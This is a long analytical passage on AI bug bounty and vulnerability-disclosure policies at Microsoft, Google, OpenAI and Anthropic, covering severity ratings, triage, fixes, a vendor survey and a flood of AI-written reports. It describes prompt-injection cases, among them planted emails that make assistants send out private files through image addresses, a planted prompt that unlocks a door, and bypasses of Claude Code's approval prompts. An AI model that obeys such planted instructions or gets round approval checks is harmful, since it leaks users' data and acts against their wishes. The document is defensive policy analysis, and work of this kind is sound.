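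Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what most people earn. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, count more than 140 reports and $50,000 in payments in the first year of Google's AI rewards, or roughly $360 per report. About one report in six led a product team to change something, which is close to the rate across Google's other programmes. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, participants at an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report. Google had picked those participants, and the open programme's average includes reports that earned nothing.

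### When planted text counts as an attack

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its consequence. The flaw is Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click something. An injection that sends stolen data out in the address of an image would therefore get a higher rating than one that sends the same data out in a link the victim has to click, even if the planted text fooled the model in the same way. The click matters because many people won't make it, but an attacker who reaches a hundred thousand mailboxes can succeed even if few people do.

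The table also lists injections that only change the model's answer, but gives no severity for them. Elsewhere, Microsoft has treated a manipulated answer as more serious if it reaches other users or affects a decision about them, so a triager has grounds to act on a report of a damaging one.

OpenAI's safety bounty also depends on what happens to the victim. An outsider's text must hijack the victim's agent in at least half of attempts and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. If the rules don't list the harmful action, the researcher must show that the harm is plausible and material.

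Google's position has caused more confusion. Its new AI programme does not exclude all prompt injection, although SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope. Both articles also list data theft among the attacks that qualify, and prompt injection through planted text is one of the main ways to steal data through an AI feature.

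ZDNET's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* gives two examples of bugs that qualify for a reward, both plainly indirect prompt injections. In one, a planted prompt makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it makes an assistant send summaries of someone's email to an attacker. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo also included data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection in the programme's scope (*Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*). Google has also paid for such a report, on a tool that connects Gemini to the code-hosting site GitHub (The Next Web, *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*).

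The misreport probably comes from the broad use of the term "prompt injection." People who follow OWASP's usage also apply it to jailbreaks, such as a user's prompt that gets a model to write an offensive poem. Google classes that as a content-related issue and doesn't pay for reports of it.

Google's rules do not exclude direct injection as a technique. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI reports before the current programme, ruled out misleading or forbidden content that a user produced in their own session. The March 2025 version accepted injections into any tool whose response helps to make decisions that directly affect other users, and set no condition on who typed the text. The current programme accepts attacks that take data from places the attacker shouldn't be able to reach, so a customer who persuades a support assistant to open someone else's file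 should qualify, even though no third party planted instructions.

Anthropic's security bounty policy, dated May 2026, covers infrastructure and code, and excludes issues with the model's content and responses, such as jailbreaks, harmful material and hallucinations. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name. A planted instruction that steals files could be in or out of scope, because it works through the model's response but causes an ordinary data leak. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic first classified one such theft as a "model safety issue" and later acknowledged that bugs of this kind were in scope. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has also paid a bounty for an injection that stole credentials through a Claude tool on GitHub. Anthropic therefore handles data theft much as the other three vendors do, but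 a researcher couldn't learn that from the policy.

The policy is more explicit about Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a mode that accepts file edits automatically, the agent can change any file in the current folder, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who switched the mode on responsible for the result. Researchers can still report ways to make the agent run a command without the approval it normally needs. In May, however, Anthropic was preparing a broader fix and warned that it would probably close such reports as duplicates.

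### Leaked prompts, training data and copied models

Many people's first successful attack on a chatbot is making it recite its system prompt. Microsoft doesn't consider this a vulnerability. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent it and publishes the prompts for its own assistant. Google's March 2025 rules accepted a report of it only if the prompt contained sensitive information. OpenAI's safety bounty has no clause on system prompts, but it covers leaks of the company's proprietary information, including details of its models' reasoning.

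These rules encourage developers to assume that users can read the system prompt, but they differ on what is at fault if a developer has put a password there. Under Google's older rule, the leak was a reportable flaw in the product. Under Microsoft's wording, extracting the prompt is not a vulnerability, and the researcher would have to report the exposed password as a separate mistake.

Microsoft rates the severity of attacks on training data by how confidential the data is. Reconstructing a confidential record is rated Important, while learning only that the record was in the training set is rated Moderate. Either is rated Low if the data was public. The attacker must also be able to reach sufficient confidence, which would probably rule out the membership test described earlier, where only 8% of the flags were correct.

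Some of the ratings are odd. In the table, extracting another user's confidential input with a crafted prompt is Important, but taking the same text through a zero-click injection is Critical. Making a functional copy of one of Microsoft's confidential models is also Critical, so it ranks above stealing a customer's input with a crafted prompt. Microsoft calls the ratings guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so a triager can correct some of these oddities.

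Google defines model theft more narrowly. Its March 2025 rules required the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, and the current category refers to complete, confidential parameters. Neither recovering a single layer, as academics have done with commercial models, nor training a lookalike on a model's answers would qualify. OpenAI addresses copying indirectly, by accepting reports of ways to evade account bans, defeat controls on automation or manipulate the signals it uses to decide which accounts to trust. Whoever ran the 24,000 false accounts that Anthropic complained about needed methods like these.

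### Misuse of a working feature

Google uses the term "abuse risk" for harm that doesn't involve a conventional security flaw. An abuse risk is a working product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A security vulnerability needs a fix, but an abuse risk is often part of what makes the feature useful, so Google usually wants to limit exploitation at scale rather than remove the feature.

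Google's rules illustrate this with a social app that lets people upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. The feature works as intended, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer can upload millions of phone numbers and build a database of users. The remedy is a quota that ordinary users will never notice.

The programme pays for reports of techniques, not of individual offenders. A researcher who finds a way to post large numbers of fake Google Maps reviews without detection can earn a reward, but someone who points out a restaurant with suspicious ratings can't. Google sets the amount from a grid of impact and probability. A report that scores high on both can earn $13,337, and one that scores low on both gets only a place on the programme's honour roll. The probability score reflects what the attacker needs to know or have beforehand and how likely the victim is to notice.

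Little of the AI misuse described so far would fit. A chatbot that writes a scam letter does something a person could do with a word processor, and Google's March 2025 rules excluded harmful uses that other tools already allowed. The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns were cases of particular offenders, not techniques. A method for making an agent send fifty thousand scam letters without setting off any alarm would fit better, because the vendor could respond by setting a limit. OpenAI's rules cover agents that perform forbidden actions at scale, but only on OpenAI's own website.

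### Harmful and false answers

Microsoft accepts the widest range of content reports. Its list includes weapons, elections, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, incitement to violence, offensive language and unequal treatment of groups. Whether a report is in scope depends partly on how detailed the model's answer is, how available the information already was and how the user interacted with the model. The response centre can't take reports of child sexual abuse material, which must go through the product's own reporting function or a separate form.

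Google directs content reports to the feedback function in each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the function records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and change the model's training. An emailed screenshot would usually omit the context and version.

OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the company gives rude language and easily searchable information as examples of results it won't pay for. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak could meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet because the usual remedy is more training, and nobody can predict exactly which behaviour that will change.

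Anthropic asks people to report by email jailbreaks and other safety problems that its security bounty excludes. Researchers apply to its universal jailbreak programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to the model and classifiers they will attack. Payment depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Participants need Anthropic's permission to describe a vulnerability, even after the company has fixed it.

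Anthropic has published rules for which cyberattack requests its classifiers should block. Fable 5 should refuse, for example, to write ransomware or develop working exploits, even though professional testers develop exploits legitimately. The classifiers should allow requests to fix known bugs or analyse logs. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin. Someone who gets one of these harmless requests past the classifiers has defeated a safeguard without obtaining anything the company considers dangerous. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore starts from how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools.

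The other vendors' rules include a similar test. Microsoft's weapons category requires information that isn't readily available to the public, OpenAI excludes what a search engine can easily find, and Google's older rules excluded harmful answers that were already online. The reasoning is sound for a single fact but weaker for a long procedure, because collecting and checking scattered public information may be most of an attacker's work. Microsoft partly allows for this with a category for content that greatly reduces the effort, expertise or resources a person needs to do harm.

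Vendors give false answers the least attention. Microsoft's category for false information requires an intent to deceive, presumably by the model's user. Google and Anthropic explicitly exclude hallucinations.

### Five sample reports

The table applies each vendor's rules to five imaginary reports. Where a rule doesn't address the case, the entry is the most likely reading.

| Report | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
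|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes an assistant send out private files | Critical, or Important if the victim must click | In scope, up to $15,000 before bonuses | In scope if it works reliably | In scope in practice, though the policy doesn't name it |
| Planted text only changes a summary | Listed, with no severity | Probably out, unless the manipulation persists | Out, unless material harm follows | Probably out of the security bounty |
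| A user extracts the system prompt | Not a vulnerability | In March 2025, in scope only if it held sensitive information | Unclear, depends on whether it is proprietary information | Out, and Anthropic publishes its own |
| A user obtains information about biological weapons | In scope if not readily available to the public, with no severity | Out, use in-product feedback | Out of the public bounty, though private campaigns may pay | Up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, otherwise email |
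| A chatbot invents a fact | Out, unless someone meant to deceive | Out, use in-product feedback | Out | Out |

The vendors agree on how to classify the stolen files and the invented fact, but not the weapons information. The same conversation about weapons could lead to an investigation at Microsoft, feedback submitted through a button at Google, or a large payment from Anthropic if the method works on enough other questions.

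The rules give too little attention to attacks that only change an assistant's summary. For example, planted text could make an assistant report that a supplier has new bank details, leading an accountant to pay a thief. The company would lose money even though no data had leaked and the assistant had taken no action. OpenAI's condition of plausible and material harm might cover this. Microsoft's table would give the flaw no severity, so a researcher would do better to demonstrate the misdirected payment than the altered summary.

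Rating by consequence also means that Critical reports can become rarer without any improvement in the model. Once a vendor has blocked the routes by which data can leave, customers are safer and fewer reports are rated Critical. But if the model hasn't improved, reports will be as severe as before as soon as someone gives the assistant a new tool.

### Are jailbreaks vulnerabilities?

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of Google's rewards. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its harm is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so preventing them all may be impossible.

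These reasons reflect a practical view that a bounty should help the vendor work out what to fix. When a researcher shows that a stranger can read a customer's mail, the vendor knows who is at risk, can rank the flaw against others, and can tell an engineer what to prevent. A vendor that pays for jailbreaks may receive many variations on one trick and still not know what to change. Brown and Jaycox accept that jailbreaks do harm but question whether a reward programme is a good way to reduce it.

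Those who want vendors to accept reports of safety failures can answer that the harm falls outside the user's own session, since instructions for a weapon endanger people who may never have used the product. Microsoft comes close to conceding this in its rules, under which it investigates weapons content but has no severity rating for it.

Assessment is also difficult in fewer cases than Google suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI have measured jailbreaks with a fixed set of questions, and Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy. Someone still has to decide whether a method is new, but panels make similar judgements when two reports of ordinary bugs turn out to have the same underlying cause.

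Defenders of the narrower scope can fairly argue that these programmes work because they are restricted. Each covers a small subject, admits only applicants the vendor has chosen, and supplies the questions. An open programme for every kind of forbidden answer would have none of these limits, and staff would have to judge unsolicited reports about insults, medical advice and explicit fiction with no agreed test for any of them.

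The argument from infinite jailbreaks is the weakest of the three, because Google already handles other abuse risks that are just as open-ended. Spammers can write fake reviews in endless ways, yet Google pays for reports of techniques that get them past its defences, and it expects to limit the damage rather than prevent every fake review. It could treat jailbreak techniques similarly, particularly if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that developers can block whole classes of jailbreaks from a few examples. A quota would help less against jailbreaks, though, because a spammer needs thousands of reviews, whereas a person seeking a weapon may need only one complete answer.

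Vendors and researchers also disagree about what a researcher has to prove. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model's answers contained only public information and gave no meaningful help to anyone wanting to do harm. On this view, a bypass matters little if its output isn't dangerous. Separate classifiers cover the most dangerous topics, so a trick that works on a mild question may well fail on a serious one.

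But this standard conflicts with how careful researchers work. Under Anthropic's security policy, researchers investigating ordinary flaws should go no further than necessary to prove that the problem exists. They can do this by opening one record in a test account, without reading real customers' files. If they show the same restraint with a jailbreak and stop at a harmless demonstration, vendors dismiss the evidence as freely available. Anthropic's universal jailbreak programme solves this for biology by giving approved participants the dangerous questions and permission to ask them, but most other subjects have no such arrangement.

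The case for accepting reports of serious jailbreaks is stronger than the case for paying for all of them. Microsoft already investigates some content issues without a severity rating, so a vendor doesn't need to work out how to rate severity before it accepts reports. Extending rewards is harder because it requires rules about novelty and duplicates, and such rules have so far worked only for narrow subjects. Google was looking for a compromise in 2024, when Brown and Jaycox announced plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their effects and recognise duplicates.

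Strictly separating the two kinds of report also weakens security. Most of these rules treat a jailbreak that a researcher finds in a private chat as a content issue, but an attacker could plant the same text in an email to someone else, where it could be part of a Critical vulnerability. The team that handles such vulnerabilities may never have seen the researcher's report.

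## How a researcher's report is processed

Suppose a researcher reports that a planted email, like the one described earlier, can make an office assistant leak a customer's account number through an image address. The vendor's staff have to confirm the flaw, judge its severity, fix it, test the fix, pay the researcher and agree on what to publish. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish parts of this process. So does the curl project, which maintains an open-source data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Curl isn't an AI feature, but its maintainers have described in unusual detail how AI-written reports affect triage.

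### Submission and first checks

A new report to Google waits up to a few days for triage, according to the company's *Frequently asked questions*. A security engineer then has up to two weeks to reproduce the flaw and assess its impact. If the engineer accepts the report and files a bug with the product team, a panel normally decides on the reward within another two or three weeks. A researcher may therefore wait more than five weeks to learn the panel's decision, and the repair can take longer. Google was receiving about 200 reports a week when it published these times.

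Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for the investigation. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that someone replied to reports within an hour on average in September 2025. The project then had seven people on its security team and received three or four reports a week.

In its first checks, the curl team dismisses reports that are wrong and moves ordinary bugs to a public list, which leaves a small fraction as real vulnerabilities. Google closes a report if the product is working as intended, if the impact is too small, or if its own staff had already found the flaw.

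Anthropic requires reproducible steps and a working demonstration. For a flaw in an AI feature, good steps would include the model version, the settings, the full conversation and the number of tries that failed. Brown and Jaycox report that Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a clear video, and can't tell whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears only once in a hundred tries. Closely related models respond differently, and a flaw can disappear and come back as engineers adjust the model.

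### OpenAI's 50% rule

To limit this uncertainty, OpenAI accepts a report to its safety bounty that planted text can hijack a user's agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time.

The published rule doesn't specify a number of tries, which makes a large difference. Suppose a triager runs the attack ten times and accepts the report if at least five tries succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of acceptance is

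Σ C(10, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 5 to 10,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten tries succeed. An attack with a true rate of 40% should fail the test, but it passes about 37% of the time. One with a true rate of 60% should pass, and does so about 83% of the time.

| True success rate | At least 5 of 10 | At least 10 of 20 | At least 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
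| 40% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 98% |

A hundred tries are usually enough to distinguish an attack that works 40% of the time from one that works 60% of the time, but they take ten times as long as ten tries. The vendor also has to run the tries itself, because a researcher could record several batches and submit only the best one. If an attack works 40% of the time and the researcher records three batches of ten, there is a 75% chance that at least one batch contains five or more successes.

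The threshold makes later work much quicker. An attack that succeeds half the time will fail five times in a row only 3% of the time, so a triager can reject a bad report after a few minutes. Ten failures in a row after a repair are good evidence that the repair worked, because the old attack would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. For an attack that works on 2% of tries, a triager would need 149 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 2%.

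The rule also excludes some dangerous attacks, since an injection that works 5% of the time can still hijack many assistants if the attacker sends it widely. The researcher may be able to raise the rate by rewording the attack, but OpenAI would learn of the flaw later. The 50% threshold is a poor guide to which flaws need fixing, though it is reasonable for deciding which reports earn money.

### Severity and routing

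Google assigns each incoming report a priority, which it uses only for sorting. A report that looks urgent may describe a feature working as intended, and the reward panel can pay a large sum for one that began at the lowest priority. At curl, the security team and the reporter work out the severity together. Reporters tend to propose high ratings, and in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg calls it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

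The image flaw could fall under either security or safety. Security engineers would treat it as a data leak, while the people who train the model would treat it as a failure to ignore a stranger's instructions. Each group can fix only part of it. OpenAI's two teams can pass a report between their programmes. Google uses a single panel that pays the highest reward available under either its abuse or its security rules, according to SecurityWeek. Choosing the wrong category at Google may therefore delay a report, but it shouldn't reduce the researcher's reward.

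Reports are harder to route when one company's product runs on another company's model. The product's developer can block the image but can't retrain the model, and the researcher may not know whose model it is. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a survey of vendors' reporting policies, recommends that developers either forward such reports or name the AI services they use and direct researchers to the right programme.

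### Choosing a fix

The vendor has several ways to deal with the planted email. The comparison below is reasoned from how each fix works.

| Fix | Speed | What it covers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outside images and links | Days, since engineers change ordinary software | Any wording of the attack, but only this way out | Some legitimate images and links stop working |
| Ask the user to confirm | Days or weeks, since the interface changes | Every action that triggers the question | Interruptions, and users who approve out of habit |
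| Update a safety classifier | Days | Attacks that resemble the new examples | More honest messages blocked |
| Disable the feature | Hours | Everything that depends on the feature | All users lose it |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Possibly many related attacks, with no guarantee | Unpredictable changes in other behaviour |

Blocking is the best lasting repair for this flaw because it works even if the model follows the email's instructions. Engineers still have to look for other ways data could get out. Asking the user to confirm suits actions that are rare and easy to understand, such as sending a file to a new address. It wouldn't work for images, since a newsletter may contain dozens and few users could tell whether a long web address contains stolen data.

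A classifier can do substantial harm even when its error rate is low. If an assistant reads 10 million emails a day and an update wrongly blocks one more legitimate email in every 10,000, users lose 1,000 more emails a day, perhaps to stop a handful of attacks.

Disabling the feature makes sense as a temporary measure when thieves are already using the flaw. Retraining might stop attacks that nobody has reported yet, but the model must still follow legitimate instructions in documents. Later adjustments can reintroduce flaws, so the vendor should rerun the reported attack on every new version.

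A vendor can respond to a jailbreak by updating a classifier, retraining the model or withdrawing the feature. There is no outward link to block, and asking the user for confirmation is pointless because the user is the attacker. These limits help explain why vendors pay more readily for reports of data theft, which an engineer can often stop within days.

### Retest, payment and publication

A vendor may apply several of these fixes in turn. For example, it might switch off images the same day, allow images from approved addresses the following week and add the attack to the next round of training. It then has to decide when the flaw is fixed. Google considers a flaw fixed only after a security engineer has verified the repair, and it invites the researcher to check it. A proper check of an AI feature involves running the attack many times, trying reworded versions and testing other ways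 data could get out.

If the vendor doesn't try variations on a reported problem, outsiders will. Stenberg describes an "army of AI-using researchers" who examine every curl fix the day it is announced, looking for similar mistakes in nearby code.

Google's panel may set the reward before the repair is finished. Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a flaw, pays once for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and may give $100 for a report that only leads it to document a risk. The shared-cause rule is hard to apply to prompt injection because, in one sense, every injection has the same cause, which is that models can't reliably separate instructions from data. A vendor that took this view would pay for only one injection report. Defining the cause as whatever an engineer can repair, such as a missing permission check, would be fairer. But a broad repair can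 still turn many separate discoveries into duplicates, as Anthropic warned researchers who were finding ways around Claude Code's approval prompts.

Google pays only researchers who give it reasonable notice before publishing, but otherwise leaves them free to publish. Brown and Jaycox describe the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google's own site publishes a report only once the flaw is fixed, and reports about Chrome become public automatically 14 weeks after the fix. Anthropic also supports publication, but asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. It sets no deadline of its own, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. A researcher whose report is moving slowly has less leverage under this rule than under a 90-day deadline.

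### Safe harbour

Testing someone else's system can expose a researcher to legal action, which is why many programmes include a safe harbour. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but it alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. The policy bars researchers from attacking other people's accounts, keeping any data they collect, or making their report conditional on payment.

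The promise binds only the company that makes it, so someone testing an assistant connected to another company's mail service also has to consider that company's terms. For tests involving the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, OpenAI explicitly requires testers to comply with the terms of any third party involved.

Jailbreak research is less clearly protected. Anthropic's safe harbour covers research under its security policy, which excludes jailbreaks, so jailbreak researchers can't be sure it protects them. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Brown and Jaycox say this exception allows security researchers to also report problems through a product's feedback button.

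### A survey of 264 vendors

The largest vendors publish far more than most of the industry. Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories. They looked for each company's reporting rules in its security.txt file (a standard place for a website's security contact), on three bounty platforms and through web searches. They found 168 documents and divided them into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal terms.

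Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a programme that doesn't pay, and the remaining 21 vendors gave only a contact address. Companies that provide AI models did best. Only 8% of them lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. For these vendors, Piao and colleagues sorted 422 passages by theme and compared archived versions of the policies up to August 2025. Two of the researchers independently classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that corrects for chance agreement) of 0.82. The next table shows how often policies listed each type of flaw as in or out of scope.

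| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Authentication | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Inference about training data | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Altered inputs | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Policy violations | 4 | 1 | 80% |
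| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors accept a flaw most consistently when they define it by the protection it breaks, such as the limit on who can see a file, and least when they define it by what the model said. The pattern is clear, but small changes in the data would shift the individual percentages. If one more vendor accepted jailbreaks, the rate would rise from 27% to 36%, and the three that did accept them make up about 1% of the sample.

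The 45% acceptance rate for harmful or insecure output is especially hard to interpret because the category combines two different problems. Harmful output is usually a content issue, while "insecure output handling", which at least one vendor lists as in scope, is a conventional software flaw in which a program uses the model's output without checking it. The acceptance rate for harmful content alone may be well below 45%.

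Eight vendors justified exclusions by saying that no impact had been demonstrated, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two said a direct fix was impossible. Thirty-three programmes published reward amounts that applied to AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

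Policies that mention AI are also more complete in other ways. About 65% commit to response times, compared with 31% of the others, and 67% offer safe harbour, compared with 18%. Adding a paragraph about AI probably doesn't cause a vendor to add legal protection. The comparison group includes vendors that give only an email address, and companies with mature security teams are more likely to have written clauses on both AI and legal protection.

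Piao and colleagues group the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors accept at least some reports about AI. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, give detailed guidance, 29 add AI to their existing lists, and eight offer an unpaid side channel. The 115 "silent" vendors have a reporting channel but no rules about AI. They may still fix AI problems, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor has done with prompt injections, which its policy doesn't mention. Of the 103 "restrictive" vendors, 96 have no channel and seven reject AI reports outright.

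Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with real incidents by linking 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, to vendors in their survey. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them. Some large vendors' policies give much more attention to model theft and altered inputs, though each of these accounted for less than a tenth of the incidents.

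This mismatch is weaker evidence of misplaced priorities than it may appear, because a chatbot's racist answer makes news when anyone can see it, while a vendor may fix a data leak without telling anyone. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They don't argue that bounties should cover offensive content, but they recommend that vendors at least track it through dedicated safety channels.

The survey also couldn't cover private bounties or internal testing, and small companies that build on other vendors' models may do worse than the vendors in Gartner's selection. It is also becoming dated. Piao and colleagues classed OpenAI among the vendors with only a side channel, but OpenAI has since opened its paid safety bounty.

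### Programme records

Google pays far more for reports from its invitation-only events than the average of roughly $360 it paid per report in the first year of its open rewards program for AI. It has published results for its first event on language-model products, and its review of 2025 covers four more events.

| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language-model event | 35 | $87,000 | $2,500 |
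| AI, Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | $5,700 |
| Cloud, Sunnyvale, June 2025 | 130 | $1,600,000 | $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August 2025 | 77 | $380,000 | $4,900 |
| Mexico City, autumn 2025 | 107 | $566,000 | $5,300 |

AI flaws earned about as much per report in Tokyo as the mixed findings did in Las Vegas and Mexico City. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts AI-related rewards that year at $890,000, only about 5% of the total. Tokyo may account for nearly half of the $890,000.

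HackerOne (2026) covers many more companies. Its platform recorded 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties in the year to June 2026. Valid reports of AI flaws rose 222% in two years. Reports of leaked system prompts rose 557% and reports of misinformation rose 455%, so many of HackerOne's customers accept findings that Microsoft and Anthropic would reject.

Rising counts don't show that AI products are becoming less secure. A year earlier, HackerOne (2025) reported a 210% rise in AI flaws and a 540% rise in valid reports of prompt injection. But the number of programmes with AI in scope had grown by 270%, to 1,121, so the average number of AI flaws per programme fell. If HackerOne counted the same way in both years, nearly all of the two-year growth came in the first year.

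The 2026 figures also show that the average time to resolve a flaw fell from 135 days to 62 in two years, while the backlog of valid, unresolved reports grew by 131%. Both can happen because the average counts only resolved flaws. If a company receives 100 valid reports a month and fixes the easiest 80 within a week, its average resolution time is short, but its backlog grows each month by the 20 hardest reports. A vendor's average is therefore a poor guide to how long a difficult AI flaw will take to resolve.

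### Reports written with AI

Language models have made it much easier to produce a report than to check one. Wordfence, a security company that runs a bounty for WordPress software, asks researchers whether they used AI. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports whose submitters said yes rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in April 2026. The true share may be higher. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, reports that when curl added a similar question, three or four people admitted to using AI and then the admissions stopped.

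In 2025 and early 2026, many of the AI-written reports to curl were made up. Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examines one that blamed a function that didn't exist for a crash that never happened. He tried banning the senders, but they could return with new accounts. Shaming them in public helped a little. Curl ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

After that, the invented reports largely stopped, but the workload kept growing. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and were much better. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI and that they are typically accurate but far too long. They often include a working demonstration, which used to be a hard part of the job. Models remain bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability.

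Better reports take longer to assess because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg estimates that each takes hours to days to assess, though the repair is usually quick. In October 2026, he wrote in his weekly report that about ten new reports were arriving each day, roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. At four hours each, assessing them would occupy five people full time.

On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. It did so because, it said, "the vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop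 reports* says that most were false or of low quality.

Money probably explains part of the difference. Google and many of Bugcrowd's clients paid for reports, and a person who can produce a hundred in an afternoon needs only one to succeed. The reports curl received improved after it stopped paying, although the models were improving at the same time. Google and Stenberg also classify reports differently. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that some of Google's unwanted reports identified real coding mistakes in places no attacker could reach. Stenberg complains of similar findings, based on combinations of settings nobody would use, but he counts them as accurate.

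Programmes have responded in several ways:

- **More proof.** In March, Google's open-source programme began requiring stronger evidence for some reports and dropped certain lower rewards. Anthropic closes AI-written reports that turn out to be false or purely theoretical.
- **Less money.** The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded scheme run through HackerOne, paused its payments because discovery had outpaced repair, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The software project Node.js relied on it and now accepts reports without paying. Google cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth, SecurityWeek reports, while expecting its total spending to rise.
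- **Time off.** Curl accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, had announced.
- **Public handling.** Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to post flaws of low or medium severity in public. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Stenberg accepts that attackers get slightly more time to exploit these flaws, but hopes that more people will help with the work.

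An AI vendor would gain less than curl from handling reports in public, because outsiders can write and check fixes for curl's open code but can't retrain a company's private model. Publishing an unfixed prompt injection would give attackers a method and bring the vendor little help.

Triage staff can also use AI. *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*, a customer story from Anthropic, which sells the model used in HackerOne's triage assistant, says that validation time fell from 20 minutes a report to five. That saving may matter little for critical flaws, which security leaders in HackerOne's 2026 survey said took an average of 30 hours to validate. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports in 101 open-source projects, found that maintainers increasingly use AI to investigate code and suggest repairs. Maintainers did more to validate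 reports written with AI's help, and followed up less on flaws AI had discovered.

Automated tools can produce valid reports. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* counts more than 1,100 submissions from autonomous agents in one reporting period, nearly half of them valid. By comparison, only a small fraction of the reports curl received in 2025 were valid, though the agents' operators may have chosen easier targets.

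Invented reports are harder to detect when they concern AI features. A maintainer can search curl's code and find that a function doesn't exist, but a fake chat transcript looks just like a real one, and a few failed attempts to reproduce a fault prove little if it might be rare. OpenAI's 50% rule lets a triager reject such a report after five or ten tries, but it means the triager also rejects honest reports of rare faults.

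## Case histories of reported flaws

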